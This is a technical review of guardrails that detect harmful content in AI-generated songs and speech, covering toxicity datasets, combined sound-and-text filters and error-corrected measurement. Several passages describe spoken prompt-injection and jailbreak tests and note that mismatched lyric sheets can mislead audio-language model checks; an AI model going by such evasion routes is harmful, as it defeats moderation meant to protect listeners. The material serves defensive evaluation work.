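On 947 test clips, VoiceSHIELD detected 293 of 300 malicious requests and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, an accuracy of 99.16%. The test was easy because voice actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio, and "malicious" meant an attack on the assistant, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Most such requests can be recognised from their wording alone, so a text filter might have done just as well, but Ranjan and colleagues compared the two approaches only on speed.

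The mistakes are more relevant to music. Four of the seven missed clips had a lot of background noise, and the one false alarm had two people talking at once. Accompaniment and layered vocals would create both conditions in many songs.

### Does sound beat a transcript?

Two speech datasets allow a direct comparison, and they give different answers.

*DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) labelled speech from existing collections as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its tests used DeToxy-B, a smaller set of 20,271 clips, 5,077 of them toxic. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) collected 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators checked these for profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and violent or bullying language.

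The DeToxy-B scores in the table are macro F1. The MuTox scores are AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic clip a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | Sound only | Machine transcript | Human transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeToxy-B, English (macro F1) | 0.877 | 0.744 | 0.934 |
| MuTox, English (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.75 | – |
| MuTox, average of 30 languages (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |

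In DeToxy-B, the sound was more useful for detecting toxic speech than a machine transcript but less useful than a correct one. The recognisers that produced the machine transcripts had average word error rates (WER) between 27% and 43%, similar to those of weaker recognisers on songs today. MuTox used Whisper large-v2, a much better recogniser of speech, and in English its transcripts were more useful than the sound. With the threshold set so that 40% of flags were correct, the classifier found 67% of toxic English clips from transcripts and 23% from sound.

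This suggests that direct classifiers help most where transcripts are least accurate, which would make them promising for songs. But the two tests differ in other ways. Ghosh and colleagues trained their text classifier on human transcripts, so it couldn't learn to handle a recogniser's mistakes. Costa-jussà and colleagues used text classifiers to choose many of the clips for labelling, which favours harm that can be detected from the words.

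Training the encoder on toxicity labels can also improve detection. In the DeToxy-B test, it raised one encoder's macro F1 from 0.457 to 0.869. The MuTox encoder stayed fixed, and training it might have narrowed the gap.

### Passing meaning from text into an audio model

A classifier trained on sound can learn to recognise swear words fairly easily, because they sound much the same each time. Bullying is harder to recognise because people can express it in many different words. One remedy is to train the classifier on both text and sound, then run it on sound alone.

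Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, did this with voice chat from the gaming platform Roblox. For each training clip, a text model turned the transcript into a vector representing its meaning. The researchers then trained the audio encoder to bring the clip's vector close to that of its own transcript and away from those of other clips. The total loss, which training reduces, was

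loss = α × (labelling error) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the transcript)

The best result came from α = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on matching the text. The finished classifier needs only audio.

The table shows average precision in English, a score that is high when a classifier ranks the harmful clips above the others:

| Category | Without text in training | With text in training |
|---|---|---|
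| Profanity | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| Average | 58.2 | 62.8 |

Racism improved most, but bullying and sexting remained difficult. The training labels may be part of the reason. Roblox labelled over 4,000 hours of English automatically, by transcribing it and running a text classifier on the transcripts. If the speech recogniser missed a threat, the clip was labelled harmless. The audio classifier doesn't need a transcript in use, but it can still learn the errors in those labels. People labelled the test clips, so the scores don't depend on the automatic transcripts.

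In *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language*, Abu Nada, Latif and Qadir (2023) trained one encoder to transcribe speech and detect toxicity at the same time. They report an average macro F1 of 0.903 and better results than earlier methods on DeToxy-B.

A music service could try either method with better data than Roblox had, because it often has the lyrics its generator was meant to sing. Training the encoder to match audio to those lyrics, instead of to a faulty transcript, might help it recognise sung words that a speech recogniser misses. The service would have to exclude songs where the vocals differ from the lyrics.

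### Harm that is only in the voice

In most speech datasets, the harm is in the words. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, created one that also covers harmful delivery. ToxiAlert-Bench has 32,561 English clips, or about 61 hours, with seven harmful categories and 20 narrower labels. A separate label gives the source of the harm:

| Source of the harm | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
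| Delivery only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| None | 16,329 |

ToxiAlert is an encoder trained with two small classifiers, one for the category and one for the source. It chose the right category (or "safe") for 80.0% of clips, compared with 70.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on this dataset. On clips with harmful delivery but harmless words, ToxiAlert was right for 92% of the sarcastic ones, 98% of the frightening ones and 98% of the sexual ones.

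Those last figures are probably too optimistic. To get clips in which only the delivery was harmful, Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences without explicit language and a speech synthesiser read them as characters with suitable voices. About 39% of the dataset is synthetic. A classifier can do well on such clips partly by learning how the synthesiser voices villains, which wouldn't help it recognise menace in human speech or in another generator's output.

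On the DeToxy-B test set, which the model hadn't trained on, a version that only separated toxic from safe clips found 80.9% of the toxic ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on acceptable clips, was 72.3%, so it wrongly flagged about 36% of acceptable clips (2 × 72.3 − 80.9 = 63.7% labelled correctly). Some of these flags may reflect different definitions, since DeToxy has no rule against sounding frightening. No service could act automatically on a check that flags a third of acceptable audio. Ba and colleagues didn't compare the model with a separate recogniser and text filter.

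### Matching known recordings

If a harmful song is already known, software can look for copies without recognising any words. *Audio fingerprinting* cuts a recording into short segments, computes a compact numerical summary of each and searches a database for matches. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (2025) points out that changes of pitch or speed, or recording through a microphone, can make a copy differ a lot from the original. Developers therefore train the software on altered copies. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, found that models built on an encoder already trained on music matched altered copies more reliably than models trained from scratch.

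A bank of terrorist songs could be large. In March 2026, a police operation coordinated by Europol reported 17,298 links on 40 platforms, with more than 1,100 hours of audio, according to Luxembourg Police's *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* (2026). The audio averages just under four minutes per link, about the length of a song, though the material also included talks.

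SoundCloud already uses audio matching during uploads, along with keyword and image checks. In 2025 it removed 42,523 files for breaking its terrorism rules, just over half of them through automated systems. But FDD found more than 550 songs that it judged to break the rules, mostly based on their titles, cover art, descriptions and comments. It analysed the audio of 30, all of which glorified violent terrorism. SoundCloud has removed about 70% of the material FDD identified since August 2025, but much of it had been online for months or years.

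SoundCloud had removed the song "The Era of Leaders", but it was still available from another user as "The Era of Leaders 3". Changing a title doesn't affect an audio fingerprint, so either the matching failed or SoundCloud hadn't compared that copy with the banned recording.

AI generation weakens this method because it makes new songs so easy to make. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes 4chan users sharing prompts and tips for making hateful songs. A newly generated song isn't in any bank. Even two songs generated from the same hateful lyrics will usually have different melodies and voices, so their fingerprints won't match.

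A song generator can at least help other platforms find exact copies of a harmful song. Udio has its songs fingerprinted when it generates them, according to Audible Magic (2025), which keeps the database. The fingerprints are meant to show where a track came from, but if moderators later judged a song harmful, other platforms could use its fingerprint to find copies. To find new performances of known hate songs, a service could align their lyrics with a recording and compute the same alignment score used to check a recording against its intended text.

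### From speech to song

Ghosh, Costa-jussà, Ba, Ranjan and their colleagues all tested their classifiers on speech, so their scores don't measure how well the methods work on singing. In the closest published test on songs, Vaglio and colleagues compared their keyword spotter with a neural network that labelled songs as explicit directly from the sound. The network did significantly worse, but its design was simple, and current encoders should do better.

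A speech encoder may be useful for singing. In *Double Entendre*, Frohmann and colleagues combined song transcripts with speech features from the audio, and detected AI-written lyrics better than existing detectors that used lyrics alone. The speech features therefore seem to capture something about sung words, but this result doesn't show whether they capture threats.

What a classifier learns from speech about delivery is likely to transfer to songs less well than what it learns about words. Shouting in conversation is a sign that something may be wrong, but it is normal in metal and punk. MuTox annotators could give a raised voice or an aggressive tone as a reason for calling a clip toxic, and ToxiAlert-Bench treats a frightening voice as harmful, a standard that many Halloween songs would fail. A classifier trained on such labels could also pass a harmful song because it sounds unthreatening,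 such as the gentle love song about arson that ADL found.

Training on songs would be the obvious solution, but there are few labelled examples:

- *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) used 100 reggaeton and trap songs labelled by experts, and worked only on their lyrics.
- Researchers at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate spent a year identifying Hindu-nationalist hate songs and found more than 500, as The Quint reports.
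- Streaming services have explicit tags for far more songs, but a single tag can mean swearing, sex, drugs or violence. In *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics*, 47 of the 214 songs that Spotify had tagged contained no explicit sexual content according to the language model.

A few hundred songs are enough for a first test of a classifier but not for training one to recognise hate in many languages and styles.

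### Bias against genres, accents and dialects

A classifier trained on explicit tags can learn to recognise rap instead of explicit words. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rap songs, 600 of them explicit, and 1,000 country songs, 50 of them explicit. A classifier that flags every rap song and no country song labels 600 + 950 = 1,550 of the 2,000 songs correctly, or 77.5%, without recognising any words. It wrongly flags all 400 non-explicit rap songs.

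Deezer anticipated this and used equal numbers of explicit and non-explicit songs in each genre. On that data, the model in the example would be right only half the time. But balancing by genre doesn't help with differences within a genre, such as between rappers with different accents.

Sound gives a classifier plenty of information about style. *MusicLIME* (2024) found that models classifying music relied more on sound than on lyrics to recognise emotion, and sound also seemed to matter more for identifying punk. Lyrics were distinctive for hip hop. Bias can enter through the sound for one genre and the vocabulary for another, so removing the transcript won't necessarily make a filter fairer.

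There is less evidence about accents and dialects. VoiceSHIELD's only false alarm was on a clip of a speaker with a non-native accent, but the clip also had overlapping voices, and a single case can't establish a pattern. Ranjan and colleagues didn't record which accents their data contained, and Costa-jussà and colleagues left the study of bias for future work. Costa-jussà and colleagues' results differ by language, with an AUC of 0.91 for Finnish and 0.66 for Italian from sound alone, so one classifier can protect speakers of some languages much less than others.

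Ghosh and colleagues tested a related problem, using acceptable sentences that contained words often used in hate speech. The sound classifier had a macro F1 of 0.540, and the best pipeline with machine transcripts had 0.484. Macro F1 is an odd measure for a test with no toxic sentences, but all the classifiers clearly performed poorly.

Song generators allow a better test. An evaluator could have the same harmless lyrics sung as pop, drill, death metal and a lullaby, in several accents and dialects, and listen to confirm that the words stayed the same. If a classifier then flagged the drill version more often than the lullaby, the difference would have to come from the sound. Repeating the test with harmful lyrics would show which styles make the classifier more likely to miss a violation.

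## Do guardrails that combine sound and text work better?

A check that uses both sound and text can be more accurate than one that uses either alone, but nobody seems to have tested this on harmful songs. The closest evidence is from a detector of AI-written lyrics that Frohmann and colleagues trained on both song transcripts and speech features from the audio. Its accuracy, averaged over AI and human songs, was 94.9%, compared with 90.7% for the transcript alone and 92.2% for the speech features alone. On Udio songs, the combination scored 87.9%, two points more than either input alone.

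Training a detector like this to recognise harm would take far more labelled songs than researchers have. Existing guardrails for harmful audio have mostly been built for speech, using two main designs. Some run separate detectors on the sound and the transcript, then combine the scores with fixed rules. Others use a single audio-language model to classify the recording as harmful or not.

### Separate detectors joined by rules

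*AudioGuard*, published in April 2026 by three researchers at the University of Illinois, describes a detailed example of the rule-based design. One part, SoundGuard, scores the recording from 0 to 1 on each of a long list of cues, including the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and sexual noises. The other part transcribes the recording with Whisper large-v3 and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a small language model that the researchers trained to label text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm. The two parts can run at the same time.

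A rule names some of these scores and sets a threshold for each:

rule fires if s ≥ τ for every sound score s and every text score that the rule names

Here τ is the threshold for that score. The operator decides whether each rule blocks the recording or sends it to a person, and ranks the rules in case several fire at once.

Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. The scores in this example are invented:

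| Recording | Child's voice | Sexual content | Rule fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice, sexual words | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes |
| Same recording, key words misheard | 0.90 | 0.35 | no |
| Adult's voice, sexual words | 0.10 | 0.80 | no |
| Child's voice, harmless story | 0.90 | 0.05 | no |

The rule requires both scores because a service may allow sexual lyrics from adult voices and will certainly allow children's stories. But a bad transcript can still defeat it. In the second row, SoundGuard scores the voice as almost certainly a child's, but the text score is too low to trigger the rule. An operator worried about this could lower the text threshold to 0.3 for this rule alone, without retraining either detector.

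Songs create another problem, because each score describes the whole recording. If a children's choir sings the chorus and an adult raps an explicit verse, both scores will be high enough to trigger the rule, even though no child sings the explicit words. Scoring every few seconds separately would solve this, except where the voices overlap.

The threshold matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. With one threshold for everything, average accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark was 0.866 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.823 at 0.3 and 0.809 at 0.7, but only 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9. An operator would have to repeat this test on songs, since singing may shift all the scores, and count misses and false alarms separately, since a single accuracy figure combines them.

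### Where AudioGuard's advantage comes from

To test the system, the researchers built AudioSafetyBench, which has 13,535 clips in English and translated versions of some of them in 16 other languages. They collected the rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Twitch, had language models write lines that break those rules, and used speech synthesisers to read the lines in children's voices or cloned celebrity voices. They also added harmful sound effects and harmless clips that a filter might wrongly flag, such as news reports and safety training.

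A system gets a clip right only if it identifies both the sound cue and the kind of content. For clips without speech, only the sound counts. The table shows this joint accuracy for AudioGuard and two general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as safety judges:

| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, sound events | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
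| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average of four outside benchmarks | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Average of all seven tests | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |

AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 is 13 points overall but only 4 points on the outside benchmarks. More than half of the overall lead comes from the speech clips in AudioSafetyBench. On those clips, AudioGuard judged the content correctly 93.6% of the time and Gemini 3 93.4%, so they recognised harmful words about equally well. Almost all of AudioGuard's lead on those clips came from identifying the speaker.

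The test made that part difficult for Gemini 3. It had to write "Child", "Unknown Speaker" or a celebrity's name in a fixed format, and a program accepted only an exact match. A general-purpose model might recognise that a voice imitates a famous politician but name the wrong one, or decline to name anyone. SoundGuard chose from a list of names it had learned. That skill is useful for blocking imitations of known artists in a song generator, but it doesn't help find a hateful lyric sung by an unknown voice.

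Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard's joint accuracy is 0.890, but its accuracy on the sound alone is 0.790. That is impossible if a joint answer counts as correct only when the sound is judged correctly. Gemini 3 has two different scores for sound events, 0.749 and 0.573, though those clips contain no text to judge. On the speech clips, the sound-only and joint scores are identical for all six systems tested, so the sound-only figures may be copies of the joint ones.

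The conclusion about speakers holds even if they are. If Gemini 3 got the content wrong in 6.6% of the speech clips and got both the content and the speaker right in 35.7%, it identified the speaker correctly in at most 42.3% (35.7 + 6.6).

AudioSafetyBench consists of speech and sound effects, and the researchers mention no singing. To test what they call overlapping audio, they mixed one of ten recordings of background noise into each speech clip, and AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793. Background noise is a much easier problem than a second singer, and the test had no clips in which the harmful words came from a background voice.

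### Training the text filter on bad transcripts

AudioGuard's method of preparing its text filter, TextGuard, for transcription errors would be the easiest part of the system to use for songs. Its developers had a synthesiser read labelled text aloud, transcribed the speech, and trained TextGuard on the transcripts with the original labels. TextGuard therefore learned to recognise harmful content in text with missing punctuation and misheard words.

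This raised average accuracy on content from 0.917 to 0.948, cutting mistakes by over a third. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the test clips were also synthetic speech transcribed by software, so their transcripts probably contained the same kinds of errors as the training text.

Song transcripts have different errors, such as missing backing vocals and text invented during guitar solos. A music service could reproduce these errors in its training data by generating songs from labelled lyrics and transcribing the songs. But if a song breaks the rules only because of one slur and the recogniser omits it, the transcript is harmless but still labelled harmful. Many examples like this could teach the filter to flag ordinary rap lyrics. The service should remove them from the training data and use another check to catch such songs.

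Labelled text in one language can help somewhat with checking others. Training TextGuard only on English improved its F1 score in all 17 languages of the benchmark, but the scores were still uneven, at 0.862 for English and 0.562 for Hindi.

### One model that judges everything

An audio-language model can check audio against a policy that the operator describes in words, without separate detectors or rules. It returns a verdict and usually an explanation. Two research groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an open Alibaba model that accepts text, images, video and audio, to work this way.

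Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained OmniGuard on more than 210,000 examples, of which 23,617 were audio. The audio consisted of 13,617 English clips from MuTox, the collection of real speech labelled for toxicity, and 10,000 written prompts that a synthesiser read aloud. Larger models wrote an explanation for each label, and OmniGuard learned to produce both the label and the explanation.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the guardrail model in *GuardReasoner-Omni* on 181,000 examples. The audio came from MuTox, SACRED-Bench (which includes overlapping speech), and a set of spoken attempts to get around an assistant's safety rules. After a first round of training, they had the model judge each example eight times and kept the hard cases, where its answers varied. They then trained it further on these, penalizing long explanations when the verdict was right. The average output shrank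 from about 280 tokens to 177 without loss of accuracy.

The F1 scores of the larger versions depend heavily on the kind of speech:

| Test | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| MuTox, real speech | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| WildGuardMix read by a synthesiser | 87.8 | – |
| Nemotron audio | – | 80.3 |
| VA-SafetyBench audio | – | 98.5 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | – | 99.95 |
| AdvBench audio | – | 100 |

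The last three tests are too easy to reveal much. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model with no special safety training, scored between 94.9 and 99.8 on them.

The MuTox scores are low partly because most MuTox clips are acceptable, which makes a high F1 harder to get. Even so, OmniGuard's accuracy of 75.4% on 1,945 clips means it made 478 mistakes. Together with its F1 of 43.7, that implies it correctly flagged only about 186 clips, less than half the number of mistakes. The two MuTox scores aren't directly comparable because the groups tested on different numbers of clips.

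Audio training seems to have contributed surprisingly little. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained a version of OmniGuard on text, images and video but no audio, its average F1 on their two audio tests was 65.1, compared with 65.8 for the full model. The model can apparently apply what it learned from written text to spoken words, which is useful when labelled recordings are scarce. The small difference also suggests that these tests, and perhaps the model, depend mainly on the words and little on how they are spoken.

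GuardReasoner-Omni might handle layered vocals better because its training data included overlapping speech, but its developers report no tests on overlapping voices. Neither group reports results for singing.

### Does a model that receives the sound use it?

An audio-language model may process a recording much as a transcribe-then-filter pipeline does. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with pipelines that transcribed speech using Whisper and gave the text to a language model. One of them, Ultravox, was built on the same language model as its matching pipeline. When both put a spoken news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In most of these cases the transcript was correct, so the language model had misjudged the words.

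Unlike Ultravox, Gemini 2.0 Flash probably made some use of tone of voice, since it detected sarcasm in 68% of cases, against 60% for the best pipeline. It was no better than the pipeline at recognising emotion. When a babble of other voices was as loud as the speaker, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, while the pipeline's fell by 2.6.

These models are old and the test used speech, but babble resembles layered vocals more than ordinary background noise does. An operator therefore can't assume that an audio-language model will recognize lyrics in layered vocals better than Whisper does. An operator that adds one as a second check should also measure how often both models miss the same songs.

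VoiceSHIELD, the fast classifier from Ranjan and colleagues, has a more obvious version of this weakness. It processes the sound once with Whisper's encoder and uses the result for both the transcript and the safety label. This saves time, but if the encoder loses a quiet backing voice, that voice will be missing from the information used for both.

### When the lyrics and the sound disagree

A service that has the intended lyrics might give them to an audio-language model along with the song. This can make the model's verdict worse, because such models tend to rely more on text than on sound.

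In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models 57,602 spoken clips, each with a transcript that contained one error, such as "is not open" for "is open". The instructions warned that the transcript could be wrong and told the models to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false text in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. Two smaller open models did so in 49% and 63%.

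Trouble understanding the audio can't explain most of this. Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly when it had only the sound. When Billa replaced the sound with an accurate transcript, so that the models had to choose between two texts, they followed the false one less than 2% of the time. Gemini also followed the false text more often in Chinese (32% of cases) than in English (8%).

A model that trusts the text over the sound can miss the errors that a check on the sound is supposed to catch. If the voice leaves out a "never", a model that also has the lyric sheet may confirm the harmless written version. A user could exploit the same bias by uploading a recording with innocent lyrics that don't match it.

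The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. In a smaller test on English and Japanese, Gemini followed the false transcript in 19% of cases with the normal warning, but in only 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Asking it to transcribe the audio before answering raised the figure to 33%.

Older models were even easier to mislead. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), a false description reduced Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy on questions about recordings from 87.8% to 1.7%. The prompt presented the description as derived from the audio, so relying on it was partly reasonable. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) proposes a change to a model's internal processing that reduces the bias toward text without retraining.

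The simplest precaution is to have the model judge the song without the written lyrics, and to check separately whether the vocals match them.

### Judging songs

No study published in 2026 seems to have tested whether audio-language models can find harmful lyrics in song recordings. That year's studies of explicit lyrics, such as *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, used written lyrics.

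Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested such models as judges of music, though not of its safety, in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* They had five open models rate 2,748 generated clips for quality and for how well the clips matched their prompts, then compared the ratings with those of music experts. On quality, the models' correlation with the experts was between 0.11 and 0.31, compared with 0.61 for a single expert's correlation with the others.

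The researchers then varied the test to find out what the ratings depended on:

- **A different clip.** They replaced each clip with another model's clip for the same prompt. All five judges' ratings of prompt match followed the clip they actually received, but only two judges' ratings of quality did.
- **A different order.** When asked which of two clips was better, four judges usually chose the same position even after the researchers swapped the clips. Music Flamingo chose the second position in 99% of pairs.
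- **Different wording.** Rephrasing the instruction moved the correlation of Qwen3-Omni, the best judge, between 0.13 and 0.31.

Judging whether lyrics contain a threat may be easier than judging musical quality, and large commercial models may be more consistent than these models. But an operator can run the same kinds of checks on a safety judge. The operator could keep the title and lyric sheet fixed and replace a harmful performance with a harmless one. If the verdict stays the same, the verdict doesn't depend on the sound. Rewording the question several ways would show whether a song passes only because of how the operator phrased the policy.

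### What each way of combining costs

In the earlier example, a service receives 90,000 tracks a day, 90 of which break the rules, and its text check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. Suppose the service adds a sound check with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the two checks make mistakes independently. These rates are again invented.

| Flag a song if | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Violations missed | Acceptable tracks flagged |
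|---|---|---|---|---|
| the text check flags it | 80% | 2% | 18 | 1,798 |
| either check flags it | 92% | 6.9% | 7 | 6,204 |
| both checks flag it | 48% | 0.1% | 47 | 90 |

Flagging songs that fail either check would catch 11 more violations a day but raise about 4,400 more false alarms. Flagging only songs that fail both would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss more than half of the violations. A service could block songs that fail both checks and have people listen to those that fail only one. At 15 seconds per song, that would take about 26 hours of listening a day.

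Combining the two checks helps less if they fail on the same songs, as they might when loud guitars cover the voice. In the worst case, the sound check finds only violations that the text check also finds. Flagging a song when either check detects a violation then leaves sensitivity at 80% but still adds false alarms.

The right way to combine sound and text depends on the kind of harm. AudioGuard's rules flag audio only when every score passes its threshold, because they are meant for cases where neither the voice nor the words would be a violation alone. A hateful lyric is a violation however it sounds, so a rule that also required a suspicious sound would miss a racist song with a gentle melody.

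When harm is only in the voice, a rule has to work on the sound alone, and a service can limit false alarms by using such rules sparingly. Ba and colleagues labelled real speech and found that only sarcasm, horror and sexual content were consistently harmful through delivery alone. Of these, sexual sounds are the best candidate for a sound-only rule in music, since few services would want to block sarcastic or frightening songs.

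## How should evaluators measure harmful audio when their own tools make errors?

An evaluator can accurately measure the rate of harmful audio with an inaccurate check if they know how often the check is wrong. They don't need to know which songs it got wrong. A filter has to classify each song correctly, and knowing that it misses 40% of violations doesn't help identify them.

Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, define the quantity to estimate. They wrote about image generators, but the definition works for audio too:

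safe rate = 1 − (harmful outputs / all outputs)

A measured rate of harmful output applies only to the kind of prompts tested. In one test, just over half of the 10,226 prompts were attempts to get harmful images, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Evaluators also have to decide whether to include refused requests in the total. If a song generator refuses 400 of 1,000 requests and 30 of the 600 songs it makes are harmful, the harmful rate is 5% of songs but 3% of requests.

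### Whose mistakes does a score count?

Developers often score generated singing by transcribing it with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the intended text. These scores reflect the recogniser's mistakes as well as the generator's, so they give evaluators only an imperfect measure of how closely a generator follows its lyrics.

*VITA-QINYU* reports a word error rate (WER) of 21% for its smaller model's singing, which may include the recogniser's errors as well as the model's. A singing synthesiser that follows a written melody had a WER of 11.8% with the same recogniser, so the recogniser's errors on clear singing probably account for at most 12 of the 21 points. The rest would come from wrong words or unclear singing, though unclear singing also makes the recogniser err more. The larger version's WER was more than five points higher, but three listeners rated the two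 versions almost equally clear (4.11 and 4.05 out of 5).

*SongCraft* (2026) compares song generators on separated vocals and reports a word error rate of 13.3% for its own model, 19.3% for LeVo and 58.8% for DiffRhythm. DiffRhythm's singing is clearly harder to transcribe. But separation and transcription both add errors, so the 13.3% doesn't mean that SongCraft sings about one word in eight wrong.

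Word error rate (WER) can rise even when the words stay the same. *HeartMuLa* includes a test of audio codecs, which compress a recording into a short sequence of numbers and then rebuild it. The team's recogniser had a WER of 14% on the original recordings and 26% on the versions rebuilt by the team's own codec.

The best control is to run the same recogniser on human recordings in a similar style. Cho, Martel and Koh (2026), in *BARS*, did this for a generator that raps given lyrics over a beat, using Whisper large-v3:

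| Errors per 100 words | Human rappers | Generated rap |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Deleted | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Inserted | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| All errors (WER) | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Judging by the totals, the generator seems to perform its lyrics about as accurately as people do. But the generated rap has slightly more missing and extra words, which fits a problem Cho and colleagues had to work on, where the model skipped or repeated lyrics when it followed the beat too closely. The differences are under a point and may be partly due to chance, but an evaluator should still compare each kind of error, not just the totals.

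The human recordings have to resemble the generated ones. *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) reports that Whisper got 5.9% of speech sounds wrong on high-quality human vocals. Those vocals are a reasonable control for clean pop singing, but not for metal or a choir.

Subtracting the error rate for human recordings from the generator's doesn't isolate the generator's mistakes either. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (Dai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech test in which human recordings had a word error rate of 2.14% in English. Of the 16 generators with English scores, 11 had lower rates, the lowest being 1.24%. Subtraction would give those 11 a negative error rate, probably because synthetic voices are easier to transcribe.

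Scores are less trustworthy when developers also train on them. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) uses phoneme error rate, which counts wrong speech sounds, both as a training reward and as a test score. It uses this measure instead of word error rate (WER) on the grounds that WER counts many errors listeners can't hear. *HeartMuLa* also uses phoneme error rate for both purposes. A generator trained this way could learn to score well with one speech recogniser without becoming clearer to people.

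The results in *HeartMuLa* suggest that training against the recogniser distorted the measured error rate only slightly. Training on examples chosen for low phoneme error reduced the rate from 10.1% to 6.8%, but training on examples chosen only for matching the requested style reduced it to 7.6%. Random variation may be a bigger problem. The same model's phoneme error rate ranged from 7.8% to 13.5% across speed settings, which the developers attributed to expected variation. That range is wider than the gap between their model (9%) and Suno v5 (13%) on English songs. Evaluators should therefore use a recogniser that the developer didn't train against, and generate each song more than once.

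### Correcting the flagged rate

A check flags two groups of songs: the violations it catches and the acceptable songs it wrongly flags. *Specificity* is 1 minus the false positive rate, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for evaluations in which a language model does the judging. The table shows the true rate when a check flags 3% of songs:

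| Specificity | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same 3% flagged rate can correspond to a true violation rate anywhere from zero to more than 6%. In the bottom row, false alarms alone explain every flag. If the flagged rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. Violations may still exist in these cases, but the check can't detect them among its own false alarms.

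To measure a check's sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need songs that people have labelled, and they need to run the check on the same songs. Evaluators shouldn't rely on a vendor's figures. Wang, Wu and colleagues found errors in five commercial audio moderation products through systematic tests (*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, 2025). The labelled set can contain a much higher share of violations than real use does, because the formula doesn't depend on that share, but the violations have to be about as hard to detect as those in the songs under evaluation.

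Both measurements are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues show how to include that in the result. If *r* is the true rate, *f* the flagged rate among *n* songs, *Se* the sensitivity measured on *v* violating songs and *Sp* the specificity measured on *a* acceptable ones, then approximately

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + r² × Se(1 − Se)/v] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the 3.4% estimate in the table above, this gives:

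| Songs checked | Acceptable songs labelled | Violating songs labelled | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | ±1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 | ±1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | ±1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | ±0.9 |

Labelling more acceptable songs helps most, because nearly all the songs are acceptable and a small error in the estimated false positive rate affects all of them. Checking ten times as many songs with the same tools hardly helps. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between acceptable and harmful songs.

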